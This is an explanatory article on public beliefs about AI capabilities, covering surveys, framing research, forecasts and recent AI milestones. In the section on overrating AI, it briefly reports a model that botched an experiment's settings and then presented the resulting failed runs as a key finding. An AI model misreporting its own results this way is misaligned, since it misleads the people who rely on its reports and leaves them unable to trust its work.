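# Public perception of AI capabilities and the influence of industry messaging

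## What does it mean to say that people think AI is intelligent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is an umbrella term for computer systems that do things people usually associate with thinking, such as answering questions, recognising faces or translating text. Public perception of AI covers what people outside the field believe these systems are and can do, and how they feel about them. Research on the subject has grown quickly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies from 2011 onwards, more than half of them published in 2023 or 2024.

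AI companies, and the people and groups they fund, address the public through adverts, product launches, interviews, forecasts and paid posts, together called industry messaging. Critics regard much of it as hype, meaning claims that exceed what the technology can do at the time. Researchers have not settled whether such messages make people overrate AI, underrate it or mainly distrust it, partly because "people think AI is intelligent" can mean several things.

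Public discussion now largely equates AI with chatbots such as ChatGPT, as Luccioni and LaCroix observe in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026). A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given a stretch of text. Developers train the model on a very large amount of writing, then adjust it using sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. A company makes the chatbot by combining the model with standing instructions, safety filters, saved information and tools such as web search.

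The product built around a model makes it harder to judge whether a belief about AI is correct. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) uses memory as an example. The model's internal settings do not change during a conversation, the text of the conversation stays available up to a length limit, and some products save information separately for later. One person may insist that chatbots forget everything and another that they remember everything, and each may be describing the product they use fairly well.

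### Capability, mind and attitude

A capability belief is what a person thinks an AI system can do, whether or not they welcome it. Mind attribution means ascribing mental capacities, such as intentions, feelings or consciousness, to a system. An attitude is how a person feels about the system, and includes liking, fear and trust. Writers on public opinion often fail to distinguish these. Biały and colleagues complain that the literature uses "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably although they mean different things.

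A retired bookkeeper who asks a chatbot her tax questions every spring might think it knows more tax law than her old colleagues did (high capability belief). She might also be sure that it has no thoughts or feelings (no mind attribution), and wish nobody had built it because her nephew has just qualified as an accountant (low liking). A survey that asked only whether she felt positive about AI would record her as a sceptic and miss how capable she thinks it is.

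Survey respondents distinguish between intelligence and experience when they judge AI. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults in the summer of 2024 to rate how capable ChatGPT was of twenty mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged 59 for the ten states related to intelligence, such as knowing, memory and planning, and 12 for the ten related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt.

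The same people also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. The researchers had taken these choices from earlier human participants. People who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence followed the advice more often, while those who rated it higher on experience followed it slightly less often. People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to act on its advice.

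Messages can also separately affect which mental capacities people attribute to AI, how much they trust it and how warmly they feel about it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*). The companion group attributed more mental capacities to the models than any other group. The tool group reported more trust in the models' output than the companion group, and the machine group felt more warmly about the models than people who watched no video.

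Surveys can't always separate beliefs about what AI can do from beliefs about whether it has a mind. "Planning" and "deciding" can describe what a system does or what a mind does, so a respondent who gives ChatGPT a high score for planning may mean that it produces good plans or that it has an inner life. Many people also think that some work requires a mind. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one perceives things and feels, for example, pleasure or pain. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No task on the list got that answer from a majority of the researchers. Many people may therefore conclude that AI could never judge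 a case because they believe it feels nothing, and a message that changed their belief about its feelings could also change their belief about its abilities.

According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), the same person may perceive a mind in an AI system in one context and deny that it has one in another.

### A word without an agreed definition

Specialists do not agree on what "intelligent" means. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reduced a published list of 72 definitions to ten criteria and surveyed researchers in language technology, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields about them. The 303 people who finished the survey agreed on some of the criteria, with more than four in five choosing generalisation (handling new kinds of data and situations),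 adaptability and reasoning.

Respondents agreed on the criteria for intelligence but not on whether AI met them. About 29% considered the language-model systems of winter 2024–25 intelligent. The figure was about 56% among students and 23% among senior researchers, although the two groups had picked much the same criteria. Of all respondents, 62% thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately. The sample was self-selected and mostly academic, and the systems have since improved a great deal, so the percentages are a poor guide to expert opinion now. The more useful finding is that people who define intelligence similarly can still disagree about whether AI is intelligent.

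Members of the public usually answer questions about AI without a definition of it. Højer and colleagues note that a large survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, did not ask respondents what they understood by AI. What people picture varies widely. The public's metaphors in *From tools to thieves* (2025) include an electronic brain, a fast-developing child, a fairy godmother who grants wishes and a wolf in sheep's clothing. The brain is mostly a claim about AI's ability, but the wolf is a warning about its motives and doesn't include an estimate of ability.

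Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" has no single referent, since speakers shift between using it for a computing method, an app, a data centre and a future superintelligence. They also argue that the term confers prestige and hints at agency whatever it refers to. If so, putting "AI" on a product makes it sound impressive before the advert makes any claim.

The meaning of "intelligent" also shifts as machines improve. Chess once counted as a mark of intelligence, but after computers mastered it, many people came to see it as mere calculation. Observers call this the AI effect. Because of it, the share of people who call AI intelligent could stay flat or even fall while the same people come to believe that AI can do far more.

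### How a message reaches a belief

A company's claims can reach people directly through adverts, launch events and the company's own posts, where the company chooses every word. They can also reach people through news reports, the product's design, friends and colleagues, or their own use of the product.

News has the longest research tradition. Framing means choosing which aspects of a subject to stress, and in what words, so that people understand it in a certain way. In the standard account, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a frame typically defines a problem, names its cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman illustrated the effect of wording with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who told people that a disease would probably kill 600 people and offered them a choice of two programmes. When the researchers described the safe option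 as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When they described the same option as "400 people will die", 22% chose it.

A newspaper could frame a chatbot passing a law exam as a story about cheap legal advice, lawyers' jobs or how little the exam tests. A single verb can also frame a story. Anthropomorphic language describes a machine as if it were a person, with words such as "thinks" or "decides". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used two versions of the same article. One refers to how the models "think" and make decisions, and the other to "the mechanisms behind them".

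Agenda-setting is influence over which subjects people think about, rather than what they conclude about them. McCombs and Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly chosen a candidate, to name the main issues facing the government. They then compared the answers with coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The emphasis in major news items and the voters' priorities correlated at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. Applied to AI, the idea implies that months of stories about superintelligence could make people think about it more without persuading them that it is close. Luccioni and LaCroix make a similar charge when they argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI systems already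 cause.

Product design can change people's beliefs about AI without anyone making a claim about it. A chatbot that writes "I", apologises and refers back to last week's conversation is easy to treat as a person. The ELIZA effect, the tendency to read understanding into fluent output, is named after a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) credits the term to Douglas Hofstadter and argues that ChatGPT's design encourages the effect. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people learned to assume a mind behind open-ended, responsive language because, for most of history, only humans produced it.

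Hofstadter's idea assumes that users credit the system with more than it deserves. That was a safe assumption about ELIZA, which matched patterns in what people typed, but it is much less safe now. A user who infers from a fluent answer that a current chatbot can do the task may well be right about that and wrong only in thinking that the chatbot has agency. Lin makes this distinction between task competence and agency.

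The influence of friends and colleagues is harder to study. McCombs and Shaw noted that most of what people know about politics comes to them second or third hand, from the media or from other people, and the same is probably true of AI for anyone who seldom uses it. A colleague's story about a chatbot may repeat a headline, and that headline may be based on a company's post.

People who use AI see its output for themselves, but using it can still quickly increase how much of a mind they attribute to it. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier work in which reading as few as three answers from ChatGPT was enough to do so. This makes the influence of industry messaging hard to isolate. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots in the same years that companies were advertising them, so a change in public belief over that period could be due much more to the product than to the adverts.

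### What surveys, content analyses and experiments can show

Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys. Survey experiments accounted for 12.4% and analyses of news media for 3.2%, so the literature contains far more measurements of belief than tests of where belief comes from.

Researchers can survey a representative sample to estimate how common a belief is at a given moment, but the survey alone doesn't show what caused the belief. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who often used companionship apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT. Those apps may teach people to see minds in machines, or people who already see minds in machines may be more likely to download the apps, and the survey results would be the same either way. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In a July 2023 survey, 33% of respondents said that ChatGPT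 had no consciousness at all, compared with 43% a year later. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that this reflects a difference between the two samples rather than an effect of growing use.

In content analysis, researchers collect news stories, adverts or speeches and sort them by topic, tone or frame. This can establish how often reporters quote company executives, for instance, but not whether readers noticed. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience, because readers interpret what they read through ideas they already hold. He also criticised coders who add up positive and negative statements as though each carried equal weight. McCombs and Shaw did better than most by pairing content analysis with voter interviews, but even they wrote that their correlations did not prove that coverage shaped voters' concerns. Editors may have been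 following voters' worries, or both may have been reacting to the same events.

Only randomised experiments test cause directly. Researchers randomly assign people to different messages, so that on average the groups differ only in what they saw. If the groups' beliefs then differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the message. Chen and colleagues kept their videos under five minutes and gave them the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. Hou and colleagues had participants read seven or eight pages of articles in a single online session and answer questions before and after. They had an extra group read alarming articles about AI risk, to check that one session could shift opinions at all.

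This control makes the experiments less realistic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their videos lack much of the variety of real messages and that they could not control how closely people watched. Hou and colleagues say that their design cannot rule out an effect of gradual, repeated exposure. The comparison group has also lived through years of adverts, headlines and conversations about AI, so an experiment of this kind measures the effect of one more message. A small result could mean that such messages have little effect, or that they had already changed people's views long before the experiment. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and keep track of what they saw and used.

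## How intelligent do people think AI is?

Americans disagree about whether AI thinks better than the average person. In a YouGov poll of 1,110 US adult citizens on 16–20 July 2026, 33% said it thinks better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The margin of error was about four points, so neither "better" nor "worse" had a clear lead. YouGov drew the respondents from a panel of people who sign up to take surveys, and weighted their answers to match the adult population.

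The result depended heavily on which human AI was compared with. AI's lead, the share who said "better" minus the share who said "worse", was one point over the average college professor, two over the average computer programmer, 27 over the average high school student and 45 over the average toddler. The lead over toddlers is surprisingly small. It means that at most 73% of respondents said AI thinks better than a toddler, so more than a quarter did not. Few of those people can have meant that a toddler knows more or solves harder problems. Some probably took "think" to mean having thoughts, which toddlers do and, in their view, software doesn't. If so, the question measured whether people attribute a mind to AI as well as how capable they think it is.

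The survey also measured how intelligent people think other people are. AI led "Democrats" by 13 points and "Republicans" by 15, but led the average person by only four. Since most Americans side with one of the two parties, the average person is unlikely to be much more intelligent than both groups. Democrats were much more likely to say that AI is smarter than Republicans than to say that it is smarter than Democrats, and Republicans showed the opposite pattern. Both groups rated the other party down more than they rated their own up.

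YouGov also asked whether AI thinks better or worse than 14 individuals, including the respondent. For Donald Trump, 52% said AI thinks better and 19% said worse, compared with 51% and 17% for Joe Biden. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom more people placed above AI (27%) than below it (23%). Respondents were also more likely to rate AI above themselves than below. People who say AI thinks better than a president they dislike may be joking about the president rather than expressing a high opinion of AI.

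Three further questions avoided this problem by asking about types of reasoning. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI is better than humans and 18% said it is worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% said worse, and on creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. People who said they use AI a lot rated it higher on all three than people who rarely or never use it.

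### Compared with professionals

YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens, between 31 March and 2 April 2026, to compare AI with people who do a task professionally. Each respondent judged a random 15 of 22 tasks, so roughly 750 people judged each one. Translation ranked highest, with 47% saying AI was better than professionals, followed by software (34%) and weather forecasting (33%).

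Respondents rated AI lowest at making complex ethical decisions, where 58% thought it worse than people and 10% thought it better, and at judging court cases, where the split was 57% to 10%. They rated it almost as low at therapy and stand-up comedy. According to Dreksler and colleagues' survey, most people also think that therapists and judges need subjective experience. That can't fully explain the low ratings, because 54% also rated AI worse at driving, and few people think a driver's feelings matter. Some respondents may have rated AI worse because they would not want to give it a dangerous or serious task, whatever they thought of its skill.

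YouGov had asked 1,122 people the same question on 8–11 August 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Both polls also asked how AI would compare with professionals in ten years. The table gives the share who answered "much better" or "somewhat better" for six of the tasks.

| Task | Better now (Aug 2025) | Better now (Apr 2026) | Better in ten years (Aug 2025) | Better in ten years (Apr 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
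| Translating languages | 42% | 47% | 57% | 45% |
| Creating software | 29% | 34% | 44% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 26% | 34% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 22% | 32% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 14% | 23% | 22% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 10% | 16% | 14% |

Views of what AI can do now barely changed in those eight months, and most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Expectations for the next decade fell more. In the 2026 poll, about as many people thought AI already beats professional translators as thought it would do so in ten years. Taken literally, these answers would mean the public expects almost no progress in translation.

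Question order may explain part of the fall in expectations. YouGov asked about the future first in 2025, but about the present first in 2026. Respondents who had just rated 15 tasks for the present may have given similar answers for the future. More people also chose "not sure" in 2026. The fall is therefore weaker evidence of growing doubt than it appears. Still, nothing in either poll suggests that the public expects AI to overtake professionals at most kinds of work.

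The change is clearer over a longer period. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, repeated questions from 2023 about how well AI does various tasks compared with people. The share of Americans who said AI does worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Nearly all of that shift was to "about as well as people", with very little to "better". Americans still rated AI below people overall on every task included in both surveys. The share who said AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Americans therefore came to see AI as somewhat more capable between 2023 and 2026, but did not come to view it more favourably.

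### Smarter than you?

The highest ratings come from people who use the systems and compare them with themselves. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a survey of 500 US adults who had used a large language model (LLM), conducted by the research firm SSRS on 21–23 January 2025. Respondents answered the question "Do you think the LLMs you use are" on a scale from "a lot smarter than you are" to "a lot less smart than you are".

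About half (49%) said the models were smarter than themselves, including 26% who said a lot smarter. Another 18% said about as smart, 20% said less smart and 14% didn't know. Women were more likely than men to say "a lot smarter" (30% vs. 20%). People with college degrees were more likely than others to call the models a lot less smart than themselves. The margin of error for the whole sample was 5.1 points.

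The gap between this 49% and YouGov's 33% doesn't show that Americans lost faith in AI between 2025 and 2026. The Elon survey left out the roughly half of adults who had never used a language model, and YouGov's results suggest that people who seldom use AI rate it lower. The questions also differed. People may more readily call a chatbot "smarter than me", because it knows so many facts, than say that it "thinks better" than the average person.

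The same survey asked people how the model they used most seemed to behave. Some 69% said that it acts, at least a small amount of the time, as if it can think and reason, though only 14% said it acts this way much of the time. Slightly more (70%) said it acts as if it understands them, and 43% as if it makes moral judgements. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked whether the model "acts like it" does these things, so a user who is certain that no machine can understand anyone could still truthfully say yes.

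Respondents in polls like these also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to say in their own words which technology first came to mind (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots, either in general or a particular one, were named by 29%. Robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*, came next with 8%, followed by images and videos with 7% and generative AI or language models with 6%. Another 4% gave a negative opinion instead of naming a technology.

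About half of adults (51%) said they don't use chatbots at all, so many people judge AI's intelligence from hearsay or from other products. The share of adults who said they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025 and 48% in February 2026. Until 2026, Pew Research Center introduced that question by defining AI as something designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Nearly all of the rise came before it dropped the definition.

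### How people think chatbots work

Some beliefs about what AI can do depend on beliefs about how it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults and published the full dataset. The education researcher Punya Mishra analysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Asked what chatbots do, 86% of respondents correctly chose the answer that they write and answer questions with text.

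Far fewer chose the answer that the survey's designers counted as correct when it came to how a chatbot does this:

| What AI is doing when it answers a question | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

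Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% choosing the database. When asked how AI learns to write, 39% said it read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers wrote down rules, and 23% said people typed in answers to millions of questions.

Language models still produce text by predicting the next word, but that description leaves out a lot about current chatbots. Developers also train models by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, people or programs score the attempts, and the training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model's word probabilities then reflect which answers scored well, as well as how people usually write. "Guessing" is a poor word for this process because developers have tuned it towards correct answers, though it can still go wrong.

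The "database" answer is less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots can now search the web. The product fetches pages and the model writes a reply using them, so a respondent who watched a chatbot list its sources might reasonably say that it looked the answer up. It is still wrong to say that the chatbot retrieves an exact answer, because the model composes the reply and can misreport a page that was just fetched. Other answers counted as wrong are also partly true, since some customer-service bots follow scripts and developers pay people to write sample answers for training. A fairer survey would have allowed more than one answer and asked separately about the model and the product.

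Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much, since they assume the facts have already been checked. The concern is reasonable, but the same mistake could also make people underrate AI. A database contains only what someone has put into it, so they have no reason to expect help with a problem that nobody has written about. People who gave the approved answer, that chatbots predict words, might also underrate AI by assuming that such a program can't reason. About half the sample (51%) knew that "hallucination" refers to AI making things up, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. The survey didn't test whether any of these beliefs change how people use chatbots.

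Most people are more confident in their knowledge of AI than these answers justify. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between 21 March and 4 April 2025. More than half said they had a good understanding of what AI is.

### Do people think AI is conscious?

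Surveys on whether people attribute minds to AI have very different headline results, mostly because researchers word the question and summarize the answers differently. In a May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience was 5% among the US public and 1% among AI researchers. The means were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave much larger estimates.

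Both groups' median estimates rose for later dates, to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100 among the public, and to 25% and 70% among researchers. The public gave a median chance of 25% that it will never happen, compared with 10% among researchers. Members of both groups were only "somewhat confident" in their forecasts.

An earlier study seems to contradict these low figures. In July 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents to what extent ChatGPT was capable of subjective experience. Two-thirds chose a point on the scale above "not at all", and the researchers concluded that most people see some possibility that language models are conscious. The University of Waterloo's press release about the study, *Is AI conscious?*, had the subheading "Most people say yes".

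The heading overstates the study's finding. The two-thirds included anyone who thought ChatGPT had even a faint chance of some slight experience. By that standard, most of Dreksler and colleagues' public sample would count too, since at least half gave a figure of 5% or more. The two surveys are therefore compatible. Most Americans did not rule out consciousness in AI, and most thought it unlikely.

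*AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites research in which around 20% of a representative sample of US adults thought that sentient AI and human-level AI already existed.

People who say a chatbot is conscious may not believe it. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious". Some survey respondents may give the answer they think the interviewer expects, especially as the media often describe chatbots in psychological terms. Others may want to show loyalty to a group, such as an online forum for fans of a companion app. Some users may be playing along, as people do with fictional characters, while believing that the chatbot is not conscious. Others may treat a chatbot as conscious as a precaution, because they think mistreating a conscious being would be worse than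 being kind to a machine.

Peters compares this with political surveys in which some US conservatives agreed that Barack Obama was the Antichrist. They did not act as if they believed it, and researchers have interpreted the answer as a show of support for their political side. A survey could test whether people's answers about chatbots also differ from how they would act by asking what they would do if a chatbot begged them not to delete it. Conversely, a user may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it.

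There is less evidence from outside the United States. The Global Dialogues, run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), have included seven rounds of surveys and online deliberation with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that 36.3% of participants had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". That question combines two different experiences, so a person who once received a sympathetic reply from a chatbot could agree without having thought about consciousness. Yet CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, a summary of the same project, reports the finding as one in three people believing their AI might be conscious.

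CIP also found large regional differences in whether participants agreed that AI will always be a well-oiled machine to them and that they do not believe in its consciousness. Between 93% and 100% of participants from Arabic-speaking regions agreed, compared with 19% to 22% in Southern Europe. A gap of more than 70 points is unlikely to be just noise, but its exact size is uncertain. The seven rounds included a little over 6,000 people, or fewer than 1,000 a round on average, so any one region probably contributed few people. Translation could also have affected the answers, because "consciousness" has no exact equivalent in some languages.

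Among participants, 58.3% said they found changes in tone and unprompted questions convincing, while 36.5% said the same of statements of empathy. A survey cited in *AI models as consciousness attributors* found that emotional expression and remarks in which a chatbot reflected on itself did more to make it seem conscious than apparent knowledge did. A model could therefore become far better at law or chemistry without seeming more conscious, and a chatty but less able model could seem more conscious. The same feature sometimes raised one respondent's rating and lowered another's.

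## Do people overrate or underrate what AI can do?

Judging whether people overrate or underrate AI requires a measure of what it can do at the time, and that changes within months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A player who thought AI was bad at the game would have been right at the start of that period but would have badly underrated it by the end.

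Whether people overrate or underrate AI also depends on the system. Someone who judges AI by a free chatbot they tried two years ago may describe that chatbot accurately but be wrong about the newest models. No one can tell whether a poll answer about "AI" is right without knowing which model and task the respondent had in mind.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, released an AI-written proof of a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to settle since the late 1970s. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its own proof later the same day (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products of entries from the grid, but the determinant gives half of the products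 a minus sign. Computers can work out the determinant quickly even for large grids. The proofs show that no comparably quick method using only addition and multiplication exists for the permanent.

Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, verified Anthropic's version, so readers don't have to rely on the company's claim that it is correct. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) on the specialist blog Computational Complexity, called the result the field's most important of the year so far.

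The same models do much worse at ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% in the October 2026 round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the employee standard.

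That result is less damning than it sounds, because Epoch's staff are specialists, and a model can fall short of their standard and still do the work better than most people would. Epoch had also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, models will keep failing the remaining tasks however much they improve.

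However, a model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have scored their points on the easier parts of each task, and that a person still has to find and fix every mistake.

### Evidence that people underrate AI

The best evidence of underrating comes from forecasts, because researchers can compare them with what happened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular survey, known as LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes 339 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. It also includes 60 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, and about 1,400 members of the US public. The institute weighted the public's answers to match the population, but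 most of this group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they are probably more attentive than the average American.

When LEAP surveyed its panel between 18 August and 15 September 2025, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, since the prize began in 2000. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The public gave similar figures.

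On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company had written out its full results in Lean. In November, Anthropic solved a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens, since one in ten such events should happen. Some panel members also had a reason for low forecasts unrelated to AI's ability. They thought the early dates were impossible because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. Still, a quarter of the experts put the chance at no more than 10% even by 2030, and many wrongly doubted that models of the current kind could do creative mathematics at all.

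Panel members disagreed about how much to trust industry claims. Those who gave high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was within about a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Those who gave low forecasts mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. A rival company announced a solution about 20 months after he spoke, so in this case the people who gave weight to an industry claim came closer to the truth than those who discounted it.

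On most other questions, the public expected less progress than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the public predicted less progress in 71% of forecasts, more in 21% and about the same in 9%. The median expert predicted that AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student several days each, while the median member of the public predicted 50%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

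### The 80% that should be 18%

The most dramatic figure suggesting that the public underrates AI is an error. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists it in the highlights of its public opinion chapter, where experts expect generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%.

The 80% and 10% figures both come from LEAP, but Murphy and colleagues give the median expert forecast there as 18%. The public's figure of 10% is correct. The main text of the Stanford chapter also gives 18% for experts and puts the gap between the two groups at about eight points, so the 80% is probably a typo for 18%. It can't be a summary of a group of experts with higher forecasts, because a forecast of a little over 40% was enough to put an expert in the top tenth.

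The wording of the question matters too. Manifold's prediction market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces it. The panel had to predict what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist, as estimated by a future edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study or a similar study. The question is about how much people will use AI at work, so somebody who thinks AI could already do half of all office work, but expects employers to adopt it slowly, could sensibly answer 10%.

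The 10% answer is not dismissive either, because the researchers had shown respondents a starting level of 2%. The typical member of the public therefore expected use to grow fivefold in about five years, while the experts expected it to grow ninefold. The corrected figures show that the public expects AI to spread more slowly than the experts do, but they are very weak evidence of how capable the public thinks AI is.

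### Evidence that people overrate AI

People most clearly overrate AI when they act on an answer it made up. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a court brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them. One of the lawyers said he had not thought the program could invent cases. A single example can't show how common this mistake is, but the widespread belief that chatbots look up answers in a database probably makes it more likely.

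General statements of trust are weaker evidence that people overrate AI. Stanford HAI cites a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which 53% of employees said they trust AI for work. Their trust could be justified. To show that it is excessive, researchers would need to know how often the AI answers employees relied on were wrong.

Colombatto and colleagues' experiment comes closer to answering this question. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed its advice more often, but they can't have been responding to better answers, because the advice attributed to ChatGPT came from other people.

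Checking for invented facts is also becoming a less useful way to find where AI fails. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) argues that the newest models' weak spots are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website covering 35 major works, which he thought would have taken people months. But when he asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, it wrote confident explanations that ignored what Auden himself had said about them. The model fixed this within minutes, but only after he complained.

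Epoch AI's staff found a similar fault in a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for them. The model set the limit on answer length too low for the systems it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the systems could do. This mistake is harder to catch than a made-up court case, which a reader can discover by searching for it. Catching it requires knowing how to run the experiment, and people without that knowledge are the most likely to ask an AI to run it.

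### How one person can do both

Suppose someone asks a hospital porter, who usually loses at *Slay the Spire*, how often the best AI models would succeed at three tasks. Reading a clock with hands is trivial for him, so he says 95%. He says 75% for making a basic chart, which takes a little training, and 45% for winning a run of the game, which is hard.

| Task | The porter's guess | AI's approximate success rate in 2026 |
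|---|---|---|
| Reading a clock with hands | 95% | 50% |
| Making a basic chart | 75% | 75% |
| Winning a run of *Slay the Spire* | 45% | 90% |

The clock figure comes from The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* (2026), which reports about 50% for the best models that spring and about 90% for people. Newer models may do better. Hong and colleagues say only that Claude Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart "most of the time", so the 75% is a placeholder. The figure for the game is Mantell and Stewart's, rounded down.

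The porter overrates AI by 45 points on the clock and underrates it by 45 points on the game. His three guesses average about 72%, and so do the three success rates, so he would appear accurate in a survey that used one overall rating of AI's ability. He would seem misled by hype in a survey that covered only clocks, and behind on recent progress in one that covered only games.

His reasoning would be sound if he were judging a person. Anyone who can win a difficult strategy game can also tell the time, because people find much the same things easy and hard. AI's abilities don't follow this pattern, which is why Mollick calls them "jagged". Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgement. This is probably partly because models are trained on scored attempts. A program can score a proof or a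 game, but nobody has written one that reliably recognises a well-designed graphic.

Surveys that ask about many tasks only partly avoid the porter's problem. YouGov's list of 22 tasks included translation and stand-up comedy but nothing like reading a clock, which few people would think to ask about. Surveys will tend to find that people underrate AI if they list tasks people find hard, and that people overrate it if they list tasks people find easy.

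### Disagreement about benefits

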